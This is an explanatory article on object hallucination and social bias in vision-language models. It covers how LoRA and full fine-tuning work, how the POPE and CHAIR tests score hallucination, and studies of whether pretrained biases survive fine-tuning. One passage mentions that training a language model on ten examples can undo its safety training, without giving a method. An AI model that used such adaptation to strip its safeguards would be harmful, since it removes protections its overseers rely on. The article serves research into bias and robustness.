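# Hallucination and bias in fine-tuned vision-language models: what comes from pretraining and what fine-tuning can correct

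## How vision-language models are built, adapted and tested

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input. Some, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, only score how well a caption fits a picture. Others answer in text, and people use them to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a camera shows. Most organisations take a pretrained model, the *base model*, and train it further for a task, a domain or a style of answering, which produces an *adapted model*. Base models report objects that aren't in the picture and treat some groups of people differently from others. Whether these faults remain after adaptation depends partly on which of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the further training can change.

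### From pixels to words

A model that answers in text usually has an image encoder, a connector, a language model and an output layer.

The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 256 vectors per picture. The connector converts these vectors into ones that the language model can take as input. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a single matrix as the connector for LLaVA, an open model on which much research still builds. The connector in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, is a small two-layer network that also merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

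From there on, the language model handles image vectors much as it handles words. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors join the vectors of the text tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The output layer then turns the language model's last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 262,000 tokens in Google's Gemma 4. The model emits one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process forces the word "fork" to depend on the picture, so it can get a high score if the preceding words make it likely enough, even when the picture shows no fork.

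### What the parts learn before anyone adapts them

The usual image encoder learns from web pictures and their captions. CLIP's training set held 400 million such pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Training moves the vector for a picture towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for the other captions in the batch. This makes the encoder good at recognising things, but the vectors can also pick up any stereotype in the captions. Qwen3-VL uses a newer encoder from Google, SigLIP 2. Google drew its training data from 10 billion images and 12 billion captions in 109 languages and, according to *SigLIP 2* (2025), filtered the data to reduce biased associations with sensitive attributes.

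Developers train the language model separately, typically on trillions of tokens of text. The connector is new, so they train it first and keep everything else frozen (unchanged). Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-caption pairs for this step, and the Qwen Team used about 67 billion tokens.

After that, the two training methods differ. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen and trained the connector and language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. GPT-4 generated these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. The Qwen Team unfroze all of Qwen3-VL and trained it on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens, some of them pure text. A fault in Qwen3-VL could therefore come from the captions used to train the encoder, the text used to train the language model, or the long joint training. Anyone who adapts the finished model inherits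 all three possible sources of faults.

### What usually stays frozen

Adaptation tends to be much lighter than this. In a typical example, *Read Before You Use* (2026) adapts two sizes of Qwen3-VL by training small add-on matrices in the language model, with the encoder and connector frozen. *OnceSelect* (2026), which works with LLaVA, also trains the connector but keeps the encoder frozen. The standard recipe for LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA that *Where to Connect?* (2026) calls a widely adopted baseline, does the same.

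A frozen encoder produces the same vectors for an image before and after adaptation. If those vectors don't distinguish a fork from a spoon, training the later parts of the model can't recover the difference. If they carry an association between certain faces and certain words, the later parts may learn to disregard it, but it remains in the vectors and can affect the next task the encoder is used for.

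Practice varies, though. Brown and colleagues describe a shift from freezing the encoder to updating it when developers build these models. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls the evidence on which is better mixed, although its own model, which turns images and text into vectors for search, gained a lot from training the encoder. Some recent models have no separately pretrained encoder. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen encoder in most sizes, but the 12-billion-parameter model uses a single matrix instead. Brown and colleagues also found that an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well on visual questions as a pretrained one, for the same total computation. For models without a separately pretrained encoder, it makes little sense to ask what came from the encoder rather than from the base model as a whole.

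### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A typical layer in a neural network multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights, *W*₀. *Full fine-tuning* lets every entry in every such matrix change, though researchers often also use the term when they freeze the encoder and train only the language model. It requires a lot of GPU memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion weights, or about 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model.

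LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the standard cheap alternative and the best known kind of *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *LoRA*, freeze *W*₀ and add a correction beside it:

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

Here *h* is the layer's output. If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns. The number *r*, called the *rank*, is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Since *B* starts at zero, so does the correction *BA*, and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, one can add *BA* to *W*₀, and the adapted model then takes no more computation to run than the base model.

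The amount of freedom LoRA has to change a model varies widely with the rank chosen. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in language models of seven to nine billion weights, has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, *A* and *B* have 32,768 entries each, so LoRA trains 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of the original number. At rank 1, which some lightweight methods use, it trains 8,192. *OnceSelect* uses rank 128, which would train just over a million weights in a matrix of this size, or 6.25%.

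The rank limits how many directions the correction can use, but a correction along one direction can still be large. At rank 1, *A* is a single row and *B* a single column, so the correction measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one fixed vector to the output. Rank 8 allows eight such pairs of direction and vector. If questions about whether an object is present all push the layer's input in a similar direction, a rank-1 update could in principle shift every answer towards "no".

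Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes needed to adapt a model to a new task are low-rank, and their results supported this for the language tasks they tried. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. Removing a bias may require a higher-rank change.

### The two faults

*Object hallucination* is stating that an image contains an object when it does not. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues give the example of a captioning model that described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench when there was no bench. They name two likely causes. The model may misrecognise something in the image, or it may rely on a *language prior*, the tendency to answer from what text usually says rather than from the image. In another of their examples, a caption for a plate of broccoli ended with "and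 a fork". A classifier given only the image proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

*Social bias* is a systematic difference in a model's outputs or accuracy between groups of people. Researchers measure two kinds. The first is unequal accuracy. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, cite models that wrongly predict reoffending more often for Black inmates. The second is spurious association, in which a model links an output to a group even though belonging to that group is no evidence for it. Hamidieh and colleagues tested CLIP models for such associations using 374 words and face photographs balanced by race and gender. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men, although the photographs showed only faces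 and so contained nothing else that could justify the match.

A model can have one of these biases without the other. For example, suppose a model is tested on 100 women and 100 men, and each group is half doctors and half nurses. If it labels 20 of the female doctors "nurse" and 20 of the male nurses "doctor", and labels everyone else correctly, it is 80% accurate for both groups. Comparing accuracy between the groups would show no bias, even though the model labels 70 women and only 30 men as nurses.

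### POPE and CHAIR

Most work on object hallucination relies on two tests. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), who devised it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 500 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and asked six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six name objects that are present. The other three name absent objects, which the testers choose in one of these ways:

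- *random*: any objects that are not in the picture;
- *popular*: the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection;
- *adversarial*: the absent objects that most often appear together with what is in the picture, so that a desk with a laptop and a keyboard might bring a question about a mouse.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, correctly answered 88.7% of the random questions, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. It recognised 93 to 94% of present objects in all three sets, so the decline came from questions about absent objects. Each set has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, so accuracy is the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers. From this, one can calculate that the rate of correct "no" answers fell from 83.5% on the random questions to 55.4% on the adversarial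 ones.

Researchers often report F1 for POPE, but it can be misleading. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") as twice their product divided by their sum. A model that answers "yes" to everything has 50% accuracy and precision, because half its answers are right, and 100% recall, because it affirms every object that is present. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%, even though its answers don't depend on the image. Li and colleagues found exactly these figures for MultiModal-GPT on the popular and adversarial questions.

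| Answering pattern on balanced questions | Accuracy | F1 | Correct "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Invents nothing, misses half of the real objects | 75.0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial questions | 74.4% | 78.5% | 55.4% |

The model that always answers "yes" and the one that never invents anything have the same F1. InstructBLIP has nearly the same accuracy as the one that never invents anything, yet it answers "yes" for almost half of the absent objects. Accuracy, F1 and the rate of correct "no" answers therefore have to be read together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *DO-Bench* that one overall score mixes false affirmations with false denials, and they also report the share of "yes" answers. This matters for adapted models because training that only makes "no" more likely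 will reduce hallucination on POPE, and may raise accuracy, without improving the model's ability to recognise objects.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, works on captions. It comes in two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

The caption with the woman, the phone and the bench mentions three objects, one of them absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and it counts as one hallucinated caption in CHAIRₛ. CHAIR uses a list of synonyms to match words to COCO's 80 object categories and ignores all other objects, so it would not count an invented lamp.

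CHAIR scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its average caption grew from 64 words to 91. A model can lower its score by saying less, so careful studies such as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also report what share of the real objects the captions mention. Li and colleagues present POPE as the more stable test because LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question. That evidence is weakened by LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" to nearly everything, which keeps F1 near 66.7% under any wording.

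### What it means to inherit a fault

If an adapted model keeps describing chairs that aren't in the image, the error may come from the base model or from the new data. Li and colleagues found that in four models, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. They concluded that the models' instruction data, which came mostly from COCO pictures, had shaped the hallucinations. That may be right, but chairs and tables are also common in web photographs and ordinary text, so the base models could have hallucinated much the same objects.

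A fault is *inherited* to the extent that it would differ if the same adaptation started from another base model. To measure this, researchers train two base models further with the same data, method and settings, then compare the results. If one adapted model mentions objects that aren't in the image in 20% of its captions and the other does so in 12%, and repeat runs differ by about one percentage point, then most of the eight-point gap comes from the difference between the base models.

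Under this definition, finding the same fault before and after adaptation doesn't establish inheritance, since the model could have learned it again from the new data. Swapping the base model may also make no difference even when the fault comes from pretraining, because both base models may have learned it from similar web data. The comparison is most informative when the base models differ in the fault before adaptation and in little else. That is hard to arrange, because released models also differ in size, architecture and general ability.

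The first of two expectations to test is that faults from pretraining persist after fine-tuning. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, while LLaVA's instruction stage added only 158,000 examples. Fine-tuning may also leave much of the model frozen, and LoRA starts from an exact copy of the base model. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the stereotypes they had measured were also present in a large dataset used to train CLIP models, so the source comes before any adaptation. If faults do persist, then when two base models receive the same further training, the one with the worse fault should still be worse afterward.

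The other expectation is that new data overwrites old faults. Further training acts directly on the model's answers, and even a small set of trainable weights may be enough to change them. If so, a good base model and a bad one should differ only by noise after being adapted on the same data, and any faults should depend on that data rather than on the base.

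## Image classifiers: when a pretrained bias survives and when new data overwrites it

Researchers first tested these two expectations on image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. These models contain no language model, and small ones can train in about an hour on a single GPU, so it is practical to build two base models that differ in one bias, adapt both on the same data and compare the results. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that biases often survived adaptation, even when the new data contained no trace of them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that new data often overwrote pretrained biases. The two results are mostly compatible because the studies used different kinds of new data.

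### Why further training can leave a bias alone

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, measures the model's error on some examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Then it repeats. Salman and colleagues begin with the simplest case, a linear classifier. This multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the label is 1. For one example with features *x* and correct label *y* (0 or 1), the gradient is:

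gradient = (*p* − *y*) *x*

Each weight moves by an amount proportional to its own feature. If the feature is zero, the weight stays where it is.

Suppose the base model has two features, with weights 1 and 2, and the second feature is zero throughout the new data. Take a new example whose first feature is 1 and whose correct label is 0. The score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The gradient is 0.73 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With a step size of 1, the first weight falls from 1 to 0.27, and the second stays at 2. More examples of this kind will change only the first weight. For an input with only the second feature present, the adapted model still gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, the same as the base model.

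This generalises beyond features that are exactly zero. Every update is a multiple of one of the new inputs, so the total change is a weighted sum of those inputs. The weights therefore can't change in any direction at right angles to all of them, and such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than features. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a linear classifier adapted on 10,000 such pictures would keep the base model's weights in at least 140,528 independent directions.

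The outcome is different if the second feature does occur in the new data but is unrelated to the label. Say the first feature is 1 for examples labelled 1 and −1 for examples labelled 0, and the second feature is present in half of each group. When the second feature is present, the model gives probabilities of 0.95 for label-1 examples and 0.73 for label-0 examples. The errors are −0.05 and 0.73, which add up to 0.68, so gradient descent lowers the second weight toward zero, the only value at which the two errors cancel. If the second feature occurred only in examples labelled 1, the only error would be −0.05, and the weight would rise above 2.

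Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that a two-layer linear network has the same problem, even if both layers train. The first layer converts the input into internal features, and training doesn't change how it converts directions that are absent from the new data. The second layer does change, so the model's final output for those directions can shift, but nothing in the data makes it shift the right way.

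Kumar and colleagues were worried about losing good features rather than keeping bad ones. In their experiments on ten pairs of datasets, training all layers gave 85% accuracy on pictures like the new training data, and training only the last layer gave 83%. On pictures of a different kind, training all layers gave 59% and training only the last layer gave 66%. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the same reasoning to explain why some abilities survive later training, which leaves features alone if they are absent from the new data and overwrites those that overlap with it. The same mathematics applies whether the surviving feature is a useful skill or a stereotype, and a version of it also covers LoRA.

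This argument holds only approximately for real networks. The same internal units respond to many patterns, so training on pictures of yellow buses might change how a network responds to yellow squares. Training also usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the data.

### Biases that survived

To test the argument on real networks, Salman and colleagues put a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. They trained one base model on this altered collection and another on the original. Both were ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They then adapted both models to other classification tasks, using pictures without any squares. They added the square to test pictures that the adapted models had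 classified correctly and counted how often the models' answers became wrong.

They adapted the models either by replacing the last layer and training only the new one, or by training all the layers. The base model that had seen yellow squares produced more errors in both cases, though fewer when all the layers were trained.

The bias survives even when the last layer is new, because the frozen layers still turn a yellow square into internal features that resemble those of a dog. The new last layer has to work with those features, and none of its training pictures contained a square, so it could not learn to discount them.

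Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the base model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted model's sensitivity. A bias that looks mild in a base model might therefore still matter after adaptation. When Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with other network designs, the bias again survived when they trained only the last layer. All of these networks resisted it better than ResNet-18 when every layer was trained.

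A yellow square is an artificial bias, so they also tested one that resembles the co-occurrence errors behind some object hallucinations. Using COCO, they trained a base model to tell cats from dogs on pictures where people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. This model tended to predict "dog" when a person was present. They then adapted it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which included people. The adapted model remained highly sensitive to people, whether they trained only the last layer or all layers. A comparison model whose base training included no people was also slightly sensitive to them, probably because pictures with people differ in other ways, such as containing more objects.

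Their third test examined social bias using CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as age and hair colour. The biased base model learned to classify faces as old or young from 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The comparison model learned from 2,500 faces from each group. Salman and colleagues then adapted both models on 5,000 old women and 5,000 young women. With no men in the new data, the model from the biased base still tended to label men "old" and women "young".

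In these three tests, the researchers had planted or exaggerated the bias. For the fourth, they used an ordinary ImageNet model, which tends to answer "chain-link fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" when it contains a yellow circle. They adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, none of which is a fence or a ball. Overlaying the chain pattern on the test pictures shifted the adapted model's answers heavily towards one class, and the yellow circle also skewed them. A model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch showed no such effect. This is the most realistic of the four tests, although the overlays are rather artificial.

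### Seven attributes out of eleven

Wang and Russakovsky also used CelebA, but their new data always included both men and women, and they always trained every layer. They built a deliberately bad base model by training a ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, only to tell men from women. For comparison, they trained three base models to detect hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then adapted each model to recognise one of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures.

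They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the *false-positive rate*, the share of faces without an attribute that the model labels as having it. For seven of the 11 attributes, the base model trained on gender led to no more bias than the worst of the other three base models. It led to more for the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

Wang and Russakovsky found three conditions that make a bias more likely to carry over:

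- *Correlation.* The attribute is strongly associated with gender in the new data, so relying on gender helps the model during training.
- *Low salience.* The attribute is harder for a network to learn than gender is. To measure this, they trained a classifier on faces where the attribute and gender always coincided, then tested it on faces where they didn't, to see which of the two it had learned. Glasses are easy to learn. A slightly open mouth is hard.
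- *Few samples.* There are not many pictures to adapt on.

Correlation and salience both had statistically significant effects, but the analysis had only 22 data points. Each of the 11 attributes contributed two, one at its natural correlation with gender and one at an artificial correlation of 80%.

To study the effect of sample size, they adapted the models on anything from 16 pictures to the full set of about 130,000. For earrings, the choice of base model stopped mattering at about 512 pictures. For bags under the eyes, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, it took about 4,096. Two teams using the same biased base model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether bias transfers because one has eight times as much data.

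This is the study's best evidence for overwriting. Different base models are trained on the same new data, and the difference between their outcomes disappears as the amount of data grows. The final models converged on the same level of bias, which the new data largely determined, but that level wasn't necessarily zero.

Training from scratch would avoid inheriting bias from pretraining, and Wang and Russakovsky found less bias in models trained that way, but those models were much less accurate when data was scarce. Other work makes it less clear that training from scratch is fairer. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy, including for the worst-served groups, but had a mixed effect on the gaps between groups. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025)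 studied a different fault, reliance on where something appears in the picture. Adapted models inherited some of this reliance from ImageNet but showed slightly less of it than models trained from scratch.

### Correcting the bias through the new data

If the new data largely determines the final bias, changing that data should help. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with a classifier for bags under the eyes, starting from MoCo, a model pretrained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. They set up the test data so that women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When the 1,024 training pictures had the same proportion, the false-positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. They then raised this proportion in the training data, either by using different pictures or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones, and kept the test data the same.

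| Women among training faces with bags under the eyes | How changed | AUC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unchanged | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | Different pictures | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | Different pictures | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 30% | Reweighting | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | Reweighting | 0.86 | −0.17 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random face with the attribute than to a random face without it, so 0.5 is chance. Moving from 20% to 30% removed about 40% of the gap without lowering AUC. Moving to 40% removed almost 90% of the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting was less effective, but it required no new pictures. With only 128 training pictures, reducing the bias took larger changes to the data.

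Part of the original 46-point gap came from the fine-tuning data. If 80% of the people with bags under their eyes in that data are men, a model will learn to associate bags under the eyes with men, whatever its pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that changing the fine-tuning data can reduce the total bias, but not how much of the reduction came from erasing a pretrained association.

Wang and Russakovsky studied a second kind of bias, in which the base model has seen too few examples of some variety of an object. They used Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs of everyday objects, and COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions. They fine-tuned each base model on 128 pictures, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, then tested whether it could recognise 15 kinds of object in other Dollar Street pictures. A model pretrained on ImageNet reached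 8.4% accuracy. One pretrained on GeoDE, which has fewer object categories but was collected to be geographically diverse, reached 13.1%.

They then doubled the share of Dollar Street pictures to 20%, keeping the total at 128. The ImageNet model's accuracy rose to 21.7%, well above that of the GeoDE model with the original data. So about 13 additional Dollar Street pictures helped more than a better base model. The GeoDE model might also have improved with those pictures, so the choice of base could still matter. All of these accuracies are low, especially since the test counted an answer as correct if the right object was among the model's top five.

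The same approach worked less reliably on faces. In one set of tests, the base model had learned only one of two varieties of an attribute. For example, it had learned blond but not brown as a kind of light hair. Raising the share of the neglected variety from 10% to 30% fully made up for this gap in 6 of 12 cases with 128 pictures, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

### Fitting the two results together

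Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That explains only part of the difference, since Salman and colleagues also trained all the layers in each of their four tests and still found surviving biases. The content of the new data seems to matter at least as much. Salman and colleagues mostly adapted their models on data that lacked the biased feature (squares, people, men or chain-link patterns). Wang and Russakovsky's new data always contained both men and women, so their models could get feedback on how they used gender.

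| Biased feature in the new data | Only the last layer trains | All layers train |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Bias survives: yellow square, people beside dogs, chain-link pattern | Bias survives in the same tests, more weakly for the square |
| Present, but balanced across the labels | Bias partly survives: yellow square added at random | New data can remove the bias: yellow square added at random |

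The lower row comes from a follow-up in which Salman and colleagues added yellow squares to the new data at random, so that the square no longer predicted any label. This removed the bias completely when they trained all layers, but not when they trained only the last one. Most of Wang and Russakovsky's results belong near the lower right cell, although their data was often not fully balanced.

The distinction between absent and balanced also explains why sample size helped in one study and not in the other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, about 12 times as many as it took to make the base model irrelevant for bags under the eyes. But none of those pictures had the chain-link overlay, so the model received almost no information about how to treat it, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

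The CelebA results in Salman and colleagues' appendix are a harder test of this explanation. Besides the set of women only, they adapted their biased age classifier on a set that was 80% women and on one that was half women and half men. In each set, every gender present was split evenly between old and young, so gender didn't predict age. With all layers trainable, the table suggests that 10,000 such faces should have removed the bias, at least in the sets that included men. They didn't. In all three sets, and whether or not the earlier layers were frozen, the model from the biased base remained more sensitive to gender than the one from the balanced base. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which set one of the charts shows, but the appendix reports all three, and they point the same way.)

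So balanced data and trainable layers make correction possible but don't guarantee it. One likely reason the bias survived is that the base model had already learned the task it was being fine-tuned for, and used gender to do it. It would have made few large errors on the new faces, and small errors produce small gradients. Training was also short, with only about 200 updates from 20 passes through 10,000 faces in batches of 1,024. Wang and Russakovsky, by contrast, searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, and their biased base model had learned gender but not the target attribute.

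Later work also found that balancing the data can fail on its own. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing bias in trained classifiers, reports that training all layers on rebalanced data gave inconsistent results when the model had already learned a strong false association. Training only the last layer generally gave less bias and higher AUC than the ordinary ways of training the full network, but it did badly in some cases, which the paper attributes to frozen layers that hadn't separated useful features from biased ones. Wang and Russakovsky cite earlier work in which retraining the last layer was enough to overcome false associations, with access to all of CelebA's roughly 130,000 training faces. The left-hand column of the table is therefore too pessimistic for base models whose frozen layers separate useful and biased features well.

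Freezing layers preserves what the base model learned, good or bad, so it can be the safer choice when the new data is biased. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes pretraining a classifier on synthetic images balanced between groups, then freezing all but the last layer before adapting it to real, biased images, to keep those images from reintroducing the bias.

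### When the new data rewards the bias

In many real datasets, the biased feature still predicts the label. Further training on such data can keep the bias or even strengthen it, as in the earlier example, where the weight rose above 2.

More fine-tuning data helps correct a pretrained bias only if it contains examples that contradict the bias. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two models on COCO images selected so that the objects in them were strongly associated with gender. One model had been pretrained on gender and the other to recognise outdoor parks. Increasing the number of fine-tuning images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference in bias between the two models. Wang and Russakovsky attribute this to the selection being so skewed that gender remained useful for prediction.

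In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) found a similar pattern in RETFound, a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, after training part of it further to detect glaucoma. Sharma measured how strongly the model's glaucoma score correlated with age among healthy eyes, where a real link between age and the disease can't explain the correlation. In a dataset of 420 eyes, where the healthy people were younger than the patients, the correlation rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50 across three runs. AUC stayed at about 0.83, so checking it alone would not have revealed the change. In a second dataset of 6,713 eyes, where age and glaucoma were only weakly associated, the correlation rose from 0.11 to about 0.15 and AUC improved from 0.83 to 0.91. The datasets differ in both size and balance, so Sharma couldn't say which explained the different results.

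In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head, a component that sets how much weight each part of a picture gets, that focused on text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays. It did so in 123 of 200 images, and still did so in 121 of those after they trained all the model's layers on X-rays. They argue that the bias survived because the text still predicted disease in the new data. It is unclear how much this affects diagnoses. When they switched off the same head in another X-ray classifier, about 5% of its predictions changed, with no significant difference between images where the head had focused on the text and images where it hadn't.

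The broadest comparison of this kind, *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023), covers six base models. It measures how similar each network's internal features are for pictures of men, women and various objects, before and after fine-tuning on COCO or on Open Images, a collection of over nine million pictures. Its "bias transfer score" is the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that the associations kept the same order from strongest to weakest, and a score near 0 means that the old order does not predict the new one.

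The last two columns below show a separate measure before and after adaptation to Open Images. The measure is positive if a network associates men with cars and women with fashion.

| Base model | Transfer score, COCO | Transfer score, Open Images | Car/fashion association before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| SimCLR | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
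| MoCo | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BiT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Five of the six models had lower transfer scores on Open Images than on COCO. Ranjit and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset overwriting more of the old associations and adding new ones. That fits the effect of sample size in Wang and Russakovsky's tests, but the two datasets also differ in content, and the associations were measured with different images.

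The last two columns seem to show both inheritance and overwriting. The first four models were pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection. Their car/fashion associations ranged from 0.11 to 0.45 before adaptation and from 0.33 to 0.43 after it, so Open Images may have brought them to a similar level. BiT and CLIP, which had much larger pretraining sets, had the strongest associations both before and after adaptation. The exact numbers are only roughly comparable across models, because similarities in different networks aren't on quite the same scale.

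Ranjit and colleagues also concluded that models pretrained without labels, such as MoCo and SimCLR, tend to pass on less bias. The evidence is thin, since SimCLR's scores are close to those of the models trained with labels. The transfer score also can't show that a model inherited its bias, because it compares the model with its own earlier state and not with a model adapted from a different base.

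### How far the results carry

Both main studies relied on small convolutional networks. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights and ResNet-50 about 26 million, whereas the language model in a typical vision-language model has billions. It is unclear whether a larger model would keep more or less of its pretrained bias. Most of the other networks that Salman and colleagues tried were less affected by the yellow square than ResNet-18 when all layers were trained. In Ranjit and colleagues' comparison, however, the models with the most pretraining data had some of the most persistent biases. *From Global to Local* (2025) examines bias transfer in CLIP, which is a more direct test for vision-language models.

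The studies also define bias narrowly. Wang and Russakovsky consider false associations and underrepresented varieties, and they say that other kinds of bias, such as stereotypical portrayals, will probably transfer differently. Each of their corrections targets one known bias. They could rebalance the data on bags under the eyes by gender because CelebA has labels for both the attribute and the person's gender, which is recorded in two categories. Someone adapting a model on ordinary photographs usually has no such labels, and balancing the data for one association may unbalance it for another.

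Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) coined the term *catastrophic inheritance* in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* for the serious harm that flawed pretraining data can cause in adapted models. By their definition, the harm depends on the base model, the new data and the method of adaptation, which agrees with the experiments on classifiers. But some of their examples are not inheritance in the sense of a difference made by the choice of base model. For instance, training a language model further on just ten examples can undo its safety training, but that damage comes from the adaptation itself. They also report that adapted models inherit security weaknesses from their base about half the time, which fits this sense of inheritance better and resembles the yellow square result.

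Neither of the main studies tested models that answer in text. Salman and colleagues' experiment with dogs and people comes closest to object hallucination, because the presence of one thing made the model more likely to report another. A classifier can make that mistake only because of its image features, but a model that answers in text can also make it because of its language prior, and correcting the image features would not change that prior.

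## Ten CLIP encoders joined to one language model: a search for bias transfer

In *From Global to Local*, a team at the University of Osaka looked for bias transfer in models that answer in text, rather than in classifiers. The researchers joined each of ten CLIP encoders to the same language model, trained the resulting models on identical data and checked whether more biased encoders produced more biased models. They found no consistent relationship and concluded that bias from pretraining is "largely irrelevant" to bias after adaptation. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it varied only the encoder, and all ten encoders had learned from similar data.

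### Two ways to score an encoder

The Osaka team scored the encoders for both kinds of social bias. They measured spurious association with MaxSkew@*k*. They gave the encoder a large set of face photographs and a description that mentions no group, such as "a smart person", and took the *k* photographs that best matched the description. For each group, they divided its share of those *k* photographs by its share of the whole set and took the logarithm. MaxSkew@*k* is the largest of these logarithms.

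Suppose a set of 1,000 faces is half men and half women, and the 100 best matches for "a smart person" are 70 men and 30 women. Men's share of the matches divided by their share of the set is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, whose natural logarithm is 0.34. The same ratio for women is 0.6, whose logarithm is −0.51. MaxSkew@100 is the larger of the two logarithms, 0.34. An even split would give 0, and 100 men would give 0.69. The team used *k* = 1,000 on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces balanced by race, and averaged the result over several descriptions.

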